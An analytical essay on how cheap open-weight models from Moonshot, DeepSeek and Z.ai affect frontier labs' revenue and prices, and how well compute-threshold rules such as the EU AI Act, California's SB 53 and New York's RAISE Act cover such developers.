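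Open models have not gained everywhere since then. On Databricks, their share peaked at about 33% in September and then settled around 31%, while OpenAI was cutting its prices. Le Monde Informatique reports these figures from an analysis by Tomasz Tunguz and cautions that the timing doesn't prove the price cuts caused the decline. Still, the pattern suggests that lower prices for closed models can stop customers from leaving for cheaper ones.

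The labs depend heavily on a small number of customers. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and these spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Kharazian called it a "crack in the AI thesis". One month is weak evidence, and Menlo's September survey found spending still rising steeply over the year. But heavy spenders are also the companies most likely to use a model-serving platform already, so the labs' most important customers already know how to use cheaper models. On OpenRouter, weekly spending has not kept pace with token use since early October.

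## How open developers are paid and how frontier labs respond

Open models account for a large share of the tokens used but a small share of the revenue. Their developers can disrupt the frontier labs in Christensen's sense only if they also find the money to keep improving their models and the labs fail to respond effectively.

Steel minimills could fund their own move from rebar to beams because each market was profitable until the last integrated mill left it. An open developer starts in a worse position because it gives away the part of its product that cost the most to make, and any company with enough chips can sell the same thing.

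### What open developers earn

Like closed labs, open developers sell access to models on their own servers, by the token or by subscription. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, points to the coding subscriptions of Moonshot and Z.ai. Demand for them is very high even though anyone can download the models, because most people would rather pay for a cheap working service than run a model themselves. Some customers pay extra to buy from the developer. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that the median developer of an open model charged nearly four times as much as the cheapest other host of the same weights.

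| Developer | Revenue earned in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | not published | $100 million in early March, $300 million in mid-June, over $1 billion in August | about $50 billion |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January to July | $1 billion in late September | about $74 billion |
| Z.ai | about $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion in August | about $66 billion |
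| Anthropic | $16.3 billion, January to June | about $67 billion, from third-quarter revenue | $1.4 to $1.5 trillion |

The Chinese figures come from company accounts and press reports, mainly LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, on Moonshot's application to list its shares in Hong Kong, and The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. The valuations are from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Anthropic's row is from Patience (2026), in the industry analyst's newsletter *Patience on AI*.

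Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but LatePost warns that its abbreviation, ARR, can also mean recurring subscription income, and that Z.ai has not said which it uses. The difference matters a lot when a company is growing this fast. DeepSeek earned $71 million in the first seven months of the year, about $10 million a month. Annualised revenue of $1 billion means about $83 million in a single month, more than DeepSeek earned in those seven months. Z.ai's August figure likewise implies that it earned nearly as much in one month as in the first half of the year.

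The three Chinese developers have combined annualised revenue of about $3.6 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together have roughly $117 billion, if OpenAI's figure is near the $50 billion that Patience gives.

Growth is also expensive for Z.ai, which lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million. A traditional software company can add customers almost for free, but every new customer of a model company takes up chip capacity. That is why Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after announcing K3, and why LatePost expects these companies to need new funding continually.

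### Collecting from the hosts

When Lindy moved from Claude to DeepSeek's model, it paid the hosting company, Atlas Cloud. 凤凰网 argues that most of the profit from open models goes to cloud companies, chipmakers and consultancies such as Accenture, which booked $1.5 billion of generative AI work in one quarter. By Menlo Ventures' figures, token use on open models grew 22.5-fold in a year while the average price per token fell by about 70%, so total spending grew only six or seven times. At 13 cents per million tokens, the roughly 2,900 trillion open-model tokens that Menlo counts each month cost about $4.5 billion a year. Anthropic earned nearly four times that in the third quarter alone.

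Moonshot is trying to collect some of the hosts' revenue through the licence for Kimi K3. According to 凤凰网, a company that rents out models as a service must sign a separate contract with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million of revenue over twelve consecutive months. The clause does not apply to smaller hosts, or to a bank that runs K3 only for its own staff. China Money Network reports that Moonshot has been discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Tencent Technology reported that Moonshot wanted a 30% share.

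An agreement like that would give Moonshot income without using its own chips. But a host that handed over 30% of its K3 sales would have to raise its price by about 43% to keep the same income, which would narrow the price gap that attracts customers.

The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that DeepSeek's annualised revenue more than doubled within a few months, helped by a price rise. 凤凰网 is more pessimistic about Chinese developers in general. It doubts that they can escape their price war, because whoever raises prices first will lose customers. DeepSeek is also building a business around its models. Its open agent software, DeepSeek Harness, had 1.54 million daily users in early November, and the company is preparing a marketplace for add-ons.

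### Who pays when customers do not

Investors cover most of the gap at the independent developers. In June DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, raising more than $7 billion, about a hundred times what the company earned from January to July. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, and the largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). By September DeepSeek was finalising a further $7.5 billion. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in September. In July it told investors that it might sell shares to the public by early 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). Investors value Moonshot at about 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek at about 74 times, compared with 22 times for Anthropic.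 These valuations make sense only if investors expect revenue to keep multiplying.

The Chinese state also supports these developers. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, took part in Moonshot's May funding round. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists further support from state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing centres, and vouchers that cut firms' computing costs. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, cautions against treating any particular low price as evidence of a subsidy, since clever engineering and a wish for market share can also lead firms to charge less.

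Other open developers belong to companies that make their money elsewhere. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, says Qwen is open because people who use it rent Alibaba's cloud. Xiaomi, which makes phones, cut the prices of its MiMo models by as much as 99% in May. Lambert thinks only Nvidia has a great reason to publish models, because people who build on them buy its chips. He thinks very few other businesses have a financial reason to publish them now that taking part properly costs billions of dollars. He expects only a few open developers to remain at the frontier.

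In October Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either. It has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Wonder, and the free model will satisfy many of the buyers Wonder needs. Advertising pays for both models. But Meta kept the stronger one closed, and other open developers may do the same as their investors start asking for profits.

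So the open developers, unlike the minimills, depend on patient investors and parent companies to keep moving upmarket. They are at least unlikely to all run out of money at once, since Alibaba's cloud business, Meta's advertising and Moonshot's shareholders are separate sources of funding. If any one of them went bankrupt, the weights it had already published would remain available.

### Cheaper models from the frontier labs

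The frontier labs still sell cheaper models. Anthropic offers Haiku and Sonnet below Opus and Fable, and OpenAI offers Luna and Terra below its larger models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found a slower fall, five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It priced whole benchmark runs, so a model that used more tokens to reach its answer counted as more expensive.

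To explain the fall in prices, Gundlach and colleagues started with open models. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms brought about a threefold improvement a year. Prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones, and they attributed the difference to competition squeezing profit margins. This squeeze explained much less of the fall than better algorithms did. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are bigger and reason for longer.

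Labs usually lower prices by replacing a model with a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of quality on OpenRouter fell by about 71% a year, while the list prices of existing models hardly changed. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 in July, and a fifth less for Fable 5.2 in November.

The labs have also responded by quickly releasing stronger models. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Taboga mentions speculation that the labs keep finished models in reserve to respond to competitors' releases, but found no public evidence for it.

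### Do open models cap what the labs can charge?

Patience argues that open models can set the price without winning market share. Suppose an open model does a job for $1, and a closed model does it well enough to be worth $2 more to the customer. The lab can then charge up to $3, or slightly more if switching is a nuisance. If the next open model halves that $2 advantage, the limit falls to $2. The lab then loses a third of its price even if it keeps the customer, and the loss would not show up in market-share figures.

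There are signs of such a limit. On Databricks, open models stopped gaining share in the autumn while OpenAI was cutting its prices. But three American labs also compete hard with one another, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at half of Fable 5's input price, probably put as much pressure on Anthropic as any Chinese model did. Gundlach and colleagues' method can't separate competition among these labs from competition with open models. If there is a limit, it is high, because companies in Menlo's survey still pay about five times as much for a closed token as for an open one.

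The cap probably applies only to abilities that open models already have. In a Fortune commentary, *The AI 'death zone' is here*, Minevich (2026) predicts that models that are neither the best nor the cheapest will not survive 2027. That is a reasonable warning about individual models, but companies can change what they offer. For example, OpenAI now sells GPT-6.2 Sol as a cheaper model, though it would have been a top model a few months earlier.

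### What investors expected

Taboga compared share prices around the releases of two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but investors reacted mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had tested it. They reacted to Kimi K3 at once, so Taboga measured its effect on prices from 15 to 17 July 2026.

| Change in price over the window | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
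| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Anthropic | no price | −1.8% |
| OpenAI | no price | −5.0% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | no price | −35.1% |

R1 was about 27 times cheaper per token than OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek said that training had cost very little. Investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips and sold Nvidia shares. K3 was not unusually cheap to run. It used about twice as many tokens as a typical model, so running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437, only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times as much as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Taboga thinks investors saw K3's developer as another supplier charging an existing price, and shares in the companies most like it fell the most. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models but have other businesses,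 barely moved.

The evidence is thin. Both windows were in an earnings season, and K3's also overlapped with a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares, their prices come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where few people may trade. Still, a 35% fall is hard to explain by general news. The pattern fits commoditisation, which also hurts cheap suppliers.

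*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) tracks US government bond yields from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. The difference also held for corporate bonds, and it did not depend on how good the model was or whether the developer was Chinese.

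It is unclear what the bond market was reacting to. In economic theory, yields rise when investors expect faster growth, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Yields also rise when investors think a catastrophe is more likely. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or expect companies to borrow to build their own systems. But the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the existing trend, and the sample leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. The study suggests that investors treat open and closed releases differently, but it provides little evidence on whether they expect open models to ruin the labs.

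### How quickly a model loses its value

A trained model loses customers over time even though it doesn't wear out. Zhang and colleagues followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly by reconstructing the site's weekly figures from archived copies of its pages. They compared each version's later share of revenue with its share four weeks after launch. The median frontier version had lost half of that share twelve weeks later and had about 4% of it left after a year.

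To find out who had taken the lost share, they treated versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had unchanged prices as a fixed point, assuming that customers' liking for these had stopped changing. Other companies' newer models had taken about four-fifths. The developer's own newer models had taken between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with one developer. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost nothing. Limiting the fixed point to versions at least a year old lowers the other companies' part to 53%.

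They also modeled how buyers choose. In this model, a version loses share at a yearly rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to ability times the frontier's rate of improvement, with a small adjustment for the version's own share. The predicted loss was about 94% in a year, and the measured loss was about 92%.

Zhang and colleagues used the same model to estimate the effect of open weights. Over the period for which they had full data, the gap in ability between the best open model and the frontier roughly halved. They estimated that if every closed lab stopped improving, each would lose about 41% of its share a year to open models at the original gap, and about 66% at the smaller one. Buyers would gain the equivalent of 18% to 49% of a year's revenue on the platform, depending on how much they care about price.

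This loss was calculated rather than observed. In the underlying data, the group representing open models consists of free services, small models and models the researchers couldn't match to a benchmark, while popular paid open models, such as DeepSeek's, are counted among the rivals. The finding that rivals take four-fifths of a version's lost share therefore doesn't show how much goes to open models and how much to other closed labs. OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than most.

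A developer's revenue lasts much better than that of its individual models. Anthropic earned more than any other developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks because it kept releasing new versions, which is expensive. With a gross margin of 60%, a version that cost $1 billion to develop must reach annualised revenue of about $3 billion within a month of launch to recover that cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of spending on new versions only replaces value that older ones have lost. A modest fall in income could therefore put a lab in financial trouble well before it had lost most of its customers.

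### The four conditions, applied to AI

King and Baatartogtokh asked whether incumbents were steadily improving their products, whether they had overshot what customers needed, whether they were able to respond, and whether they had floundered.

The frontier labs are clearly improving their products, as their steady run of new models shows.

Overshoot, where customers already have all the ability they can use, depends on the kind of work. Where it occurs, a better model should not win many customers. Using OpenRouter data, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the same increase in ability multiplied a model's share about twentyfold in programming but less than twofold in trivia, where the data can't rule out no effect at all. Customers also use newer models for programming than for translation. The average programming token in 2026 came from a model nine weeks old, and only 0.2% came from models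 more than a year old. For translation, the average age was 25 weeks, and 12% of tokens came from models more than a year old. Programming accounts for about half the traffic that OpenRouter sorts by use, so overshoot applies to a minority of the work.

The frontier labs are responding to cheap open models. The disk drive makers Igami studied held back mainly to protect sales of their older products, but OpenAI hasn't held back, since GPT-6.2 Sol competes directly with its own more expensive models. The labs can't respond everywhere, though, because they don't serve China and can't give a customer permanent control of a model without publishing or licensing its weights.

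Frontier labs have not floundered so far. Patience reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The company had a net loss of more than $80 billion in the first half, mostly because of how it accounts for its financing agreements. Its reliance on two customers for about a fifth of first-half revenue is a more serious weakness. Google comes closest to an exception. Menlo's survey found that Google's share of company spending on model APIs more than halved in the year to September 2026, but Anthropic's share rose by more than Google's fell, and open models' share also fell.

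So AI meets two conditions outright, meets the one about overshoot in some markets, and doesn't meet the last.

Supporters of the theory can reply that disruption takes years. Minimills were selling rebar in the 1960s but did not finish taking the market for beams until the mid-1990s. The integrated mills' margins rose in the early stages. Anthropic's profit in 2026 is what we would expect early in a disruption, so it cannot refute the theory.

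The reply is correct, but it also means that early growth in open models' token share can't confirm the theory. AI already differs from steel in some ways. The frontier labs are still competing for low-priced work, whereas the integrated mills gave up rebar. The minimills also made money on each step, while Z.ai loses two yuan for each one it earns. AI is changing much faster than steel did, so any disruption should show up sooner. If open models' token share keeps rising for another two years while their share of company spending stays near 4%, that will be strong evidence against disruption.

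### What to expect in each market

With overshoot treated as something to check in each market, and incumbents assumed to fight back, the theory makes different predictions for different customers.

| Market | Do customers still pay for more ability? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult programming and long agent tasks | Yes | Frontier labs keep most of the money, but each new model commands a premium for only a few months |
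| Routine coding, support and document work | Rarely | Open models and the labs' small models share the work at prices near the cost of computing |
| Translation and simple questions | Hardly | Customers change models slowly, and mostly for price |
| Consumer chat subscriptions | Some do | Labs keep their users, who have habits and saved conversations |
| Private, offline or heavily retrained models | They need control more | Open models win, mostly without taking existing sales from the labs |
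| China | They can't buy from Anthropic or OpenAI | Chinese developers keep the market |

Only the second row looks much like the steel story, and there the labs' most likely loss is profit on cheap work. The prediction for consumer subscriptions is the least certain, because nearly all the evidence comes from businesses and software developers.

Large companies in regulated industries could stay with the frontier labs or switch to open models. Taboga thinks the labs' best protection in this market is trust, because a bank needs a supplier that will sign a contract, document how it handles data and accept liability, and it doesn't get one by downloading a model. But Microsoft and Amazon already have such contracts with most large companies. If their talks with Moonshot succeed, a bank could rent Kimi from a supplier it already trusts, and the labs would have to compete for that customer on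 their models' ability and price alone.

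## Rules aimed at a few large developers

Most laws on frontier AI apply only to large developers, so how much cheap open models weaken them depends on how lawmakers measure size. The usual measure is the amount of computation used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a proxy for risk because developers can estimate it before training starts and the models trained with the most computation have usually been the most capable. Some laws add a test of the developer's revenue, and one influential proposal would base coverage only on characteristics of the company.

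### Where the laws stand

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a possible systemic risk, and its developer must take measures against dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Commission can also put a model trained with less computation in this category because of its capabilities (Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models*). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Three weeks after gaining these powers, it sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's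 first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases, and Cornelißen (2026) considered this remark new for Brussels (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. These "frontier developers" must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

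New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments replaced the original definition of large developers, which was based on computation, with California's $500 million test. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and help pay for the office that supervises them.

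Illinois has since enacted a similar law, the first to require outside audits. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that only a few companies may currently meet both the revenue and computation tests.

Congress might replace all three. In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. A power to block releases would be much stronger than anything in the state laws, but it would work best on companies that have to ask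 before they release a model. If a Chinese developer published a model's weights, the US government could stop American firms from hosting them but could not stop the release.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

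1. Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards, including whether they break into other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor to check the same thing.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the whole arrangement.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies (with SpaceX now in place of xAI, which it owns) agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the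 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nothing else binds the companies to it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The Accord applies to any company that signs it, so it has no threshold that an efficient model could fall below. Most of the six signatories have released the weights of at least one model. The Accord's weakness is that no Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon, which makes the strongest American open-weight model on Raschka's measure.

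### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that lawmakers should stop using thresholds based on training operations altogether. (Dean Ball later warned, while at OpenAI, about a world dominated by open-weight models.) Its main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. o1 improved mainly because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, not through the much larger training run that many people had expected to produce the next leap. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

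They also think regulators would struggle to decide what to count, such as the operations wasted when a training run fails and is restarted, or the computation one model uses to write training data for another. It would also be unclear whether a new model trained below the line is covered if the company used a covered model to invent its more efficient design. Lawmakers could settle each question, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the line.

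The alternative is to regulate any company that spends a lot on developing advanced AI, whatever models it makes. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators could then examine company practices that aren't tied to any one model, such as how well the company protects its technical secrets or screens its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the bank because its products change too quickly to approve one by one.

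I think the proposal is right about the large labs. A company like OpenAI shouldn't escape supervision just because its newest model was cheap to train. But the high spending trigger also makes the proposal weak against cheap open models, because it is meant to leave smaller companies alone.

Z.ai was probably spending too little on research in early 2026 to meet the sample trigger of $1 billion a year. Its revenue and losses for the first half of the year imply total costs of roughly 3 billion yuan, or about $450 million. Even if all of that had gone to research, the annual rate would have been about $900 million. Yet by September its GLM-5.3 model could build complete, working cyberattacks without human help. Z.ai's spending will probably reach $1 billion soon, and lawmakers could set a lower trigger, but that would also cover many companies whose models pose no special danger.

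### How quickly a computation threshold ages

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes C operations to train today, and better methods divide that requirement by a factor g each year. After t years the same ability takes C/g^t operations. The requirement has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, which gives

t = log 10 / log g.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms bring about a threefold gain each year, though they measured the cost of running models. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for training, with the computation needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months. With g = 3, the computation needed to match a model trained at the threshold falls by a factor of ten every 2.1 years.

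The American thresholds date back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The 10^26 threshold is therefore just over three years old.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years for a threshold to lose a factor of ten | Operations needed after three years for what once took 10^26 |
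|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 8 × 10^23 |

With a threefold gain each year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 now needs less than half the European threshold, so a developer could reproduce it without automatically triggering either rule. This hardly matters for that ability, because models have moved far beyond it, but the abilities that worry governments now will also come to need less computation.

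Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that this has already happened with recent models. They put GPT-5's training compute at 66 septillion operations, below California's threshold of 100 septillion, so one of the leading closed models of 2025 may not have been a "frontier model" under Californian law. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, used about 6 septillion, which is below the European threshold as well.

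### Gains that the count misses

Some improvements add no training computation. A reasoning model does better when it has more time to reason, and a group of small models working together may match a single large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that the group is safer because each model took less computation to train. The California and New York laws count the computation used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which covers part of what has changed since 2024, but not the computation used to run the model.

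Distillation probably opens a larger gap, because only the developer's own operations clearly count towards its total. If a regulator also counted the computation that produced the other model's answers, the total would rise only a little, because inference takes so little computation.

Computation thresholds can also miss people who modify a released model. California counts someone as a frontier developer only if the computation they have used themselves passes the threshold. Harvey retrained Kimi K3 for legal work and Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but neither would be covered unless its own work used that much computation. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the changes took more than a third of the original training computation. For K2.5, that would be about 2 septillion operations, and removing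 a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) doubts for these reasons that definitions based on operations can last. LawAI, a research institute that commented on California's policy during its development, defends them as a first filter. In its view, regulators can easily use a threshold to identify which models deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do should then determine how strict the rules are. This approach is sensible for models above the threshold, but it does nothing about a dangerous model below it unless someone tests that one too.

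The EU's power to designate smaller models helps here, because the Commission could use results like the British government's tests of open models as grounds for covering them. California will review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but state officials must recommend changes that keep the law aimed at models and developers "at the frontier". As frontier models grow, that could mean raising the threshold, which would leave more of the models behind them uncovered. The legislators recognized in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

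### The large developers still get there first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give the best reply to this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguish two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, gets more out of its budget. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a small company can build last year's best model, and OpenAI can use the same method to build something nobody has built before.

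New abilities should still tend to appear first at the companies with the most computing power. A rule that covers only those companies can reveal a dangerous ability when it first appears, even if it can't stop the ability from spreading later. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend using the time before it spreads to prepare for it to become common, for example by building defences against it.

The formula for the threshold also gives the length of that interval. A developer with ten times its rival's computation leads by log 10 / log g years, or 2.1 years if g = 3 and both use the same methods. The measured lead is much shorter. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5, which implies a lead of 2.2 years, yet K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in less than six months. Better methods alone would explain this only if they improved more than a hundredfold a year, which is not plausible. Distillation,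 copying of published methods, and benchmarks that overstate open models' abilities probably account for most of the difference.

Regulators who relied on the formula would therefore expect about two years of warning but might get six months. The warning is still worth having, particularly if the large developers have to disclose dangerous abilities they find in unreleased models.

Under California's law, a developer doesn't have to count a risk as catastrophic if its model only gives out information that people can easily find elsewhere. This exemption doesn't cover information that is available only from other AI models. Anthropic, for example, can't drop a biological risk from its assessments just because Kimi would give the same answer.

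### Would the rules cover Moonshot and DeepSeek?

In the late summer of 2026 both companies reached annualised revenue of about $1 billion, twice California's threshold for a large frontier developer. But the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and both earned far less than $500 million in 2025, so neither could have qualified in 2026.

Moonshot and DeepSeek may pass the revenue test in 2027. If Moonshot's monthly revenue rose smoothly between the figures LatePost reported and then stayed level from August, it will earn about $540 million in 2026. DeepSeek earned $71 million from January to July. If its monthly revenue then climbed steadily to $83 million in September and stayed there, it would earn about $450 million for the year, so it needs a little more growth in the final quarter to qualify. Revenue from affiliates could also lift it over the threshold. DeepSeek's founder,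 Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the fund's revenue would count if he controls both companies.

Revenue matters only if a company is a frontier developer, which depends on training computation. Of Moonshot's models from before the autumn, Kimi K3 is the most likely to have passed the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for every token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. K3 has about 104 billion parameters active at a time, so training it takes about 620 billion operations per token. It would reach the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained an earlier model, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

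K3 therefore probably passed the European threshold, because reinforcement learning would have added to the total even if Moonshot used no more text than before. To pass the Californian threshold, K3 would have needed about ten times as much text as K2, or a vast amount of reinforcement learning. This estimate could be wrong, since developers now use much more reinforcement learning than before. But K3 seems to have been below the Californian threshold even though it came within a few points of Claude Fable 5 on a coding benchmark. Unless Moonshot had another model above that threshold, it would have no obligations under California's rules, whatever its revenue.

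DeepSeek's position is less clear. Its V3 model, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3 septillion operations, a third of the European threshold. Its newer models are larger, and at least the biggest may exceed the threshold.

### Enforcement against a foreign developer

The Act covers a company outside the EU if it offers its AI in the European market or if organisations in the EU use the output, as 高 reports. Foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless their models are free and open-source and pose no systemic risk. Kimi K3 might not qualify for this exemption even if it were below the threshold, because Moonshot's licence restricts large commercial hosts.

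New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the amended bill from the New York State Senate. If a data centre in New York runs a Moonshot model above the threshold, the law plausibly applies to Moonshot, even though it has no office there. The duties fall on Moonshot, not the hosting company. One clause sets penalties for "any person" who operates such a model without a filed statement. A state lawyer might try to use it against a host, but a court could easily reject that because only large developers have to file the statement.

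CSIS found the same limit in SB 53 and RAISE as a whole, since both put obligations only on developers. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

A regulator would then have to make a company in Beijing or Hangzhou comply. It would first have to establish how many operations the company had used, which outsiders can only estimate. Revenue is easier to check, especially if Moonshot goes ahead with its Hong Kong listing and has to publish audited accounts. Collecting a fine would be harder than imposing one. A European fine of €15 million, about a quarter of what DeepSeek earned from January to July, might matter to its managers if the company had to pay it, but New York's $1 million fine would hardly matter.

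Commercial ties give governments more leverage than fines do. If Moonshot's revenue-sharing talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google succeed, American regulators could press those companies to stop offering or paying for K3 until Moonshot publishes its safety documents. A developer that wants European banks as customers likewise has a reason to answer letters from the AI Office. This leverage works only while a company wants to sell in the West, and it cannot bring back weights that people have already downloaded.

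Chinese developers sometimes accept foreign safety rules. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and MiniMax were among the 20 companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at an international summit in May 2024. The commitments are voluntary and weaker than the laws. An agreement with the Chinese government would do more, because it could apply the same requirements to Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai at once.

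### What displacement and diffusion do to each rule

The spread of AI capabilities weakens computation thresholds the most. The thresholds fail when someone reproduces a dangerous ability using less computation than the limit, which can happen even if the frontier labs keep all their customers. Losing customers would affect the thresholds only if the labs could no longer afford to train large models.

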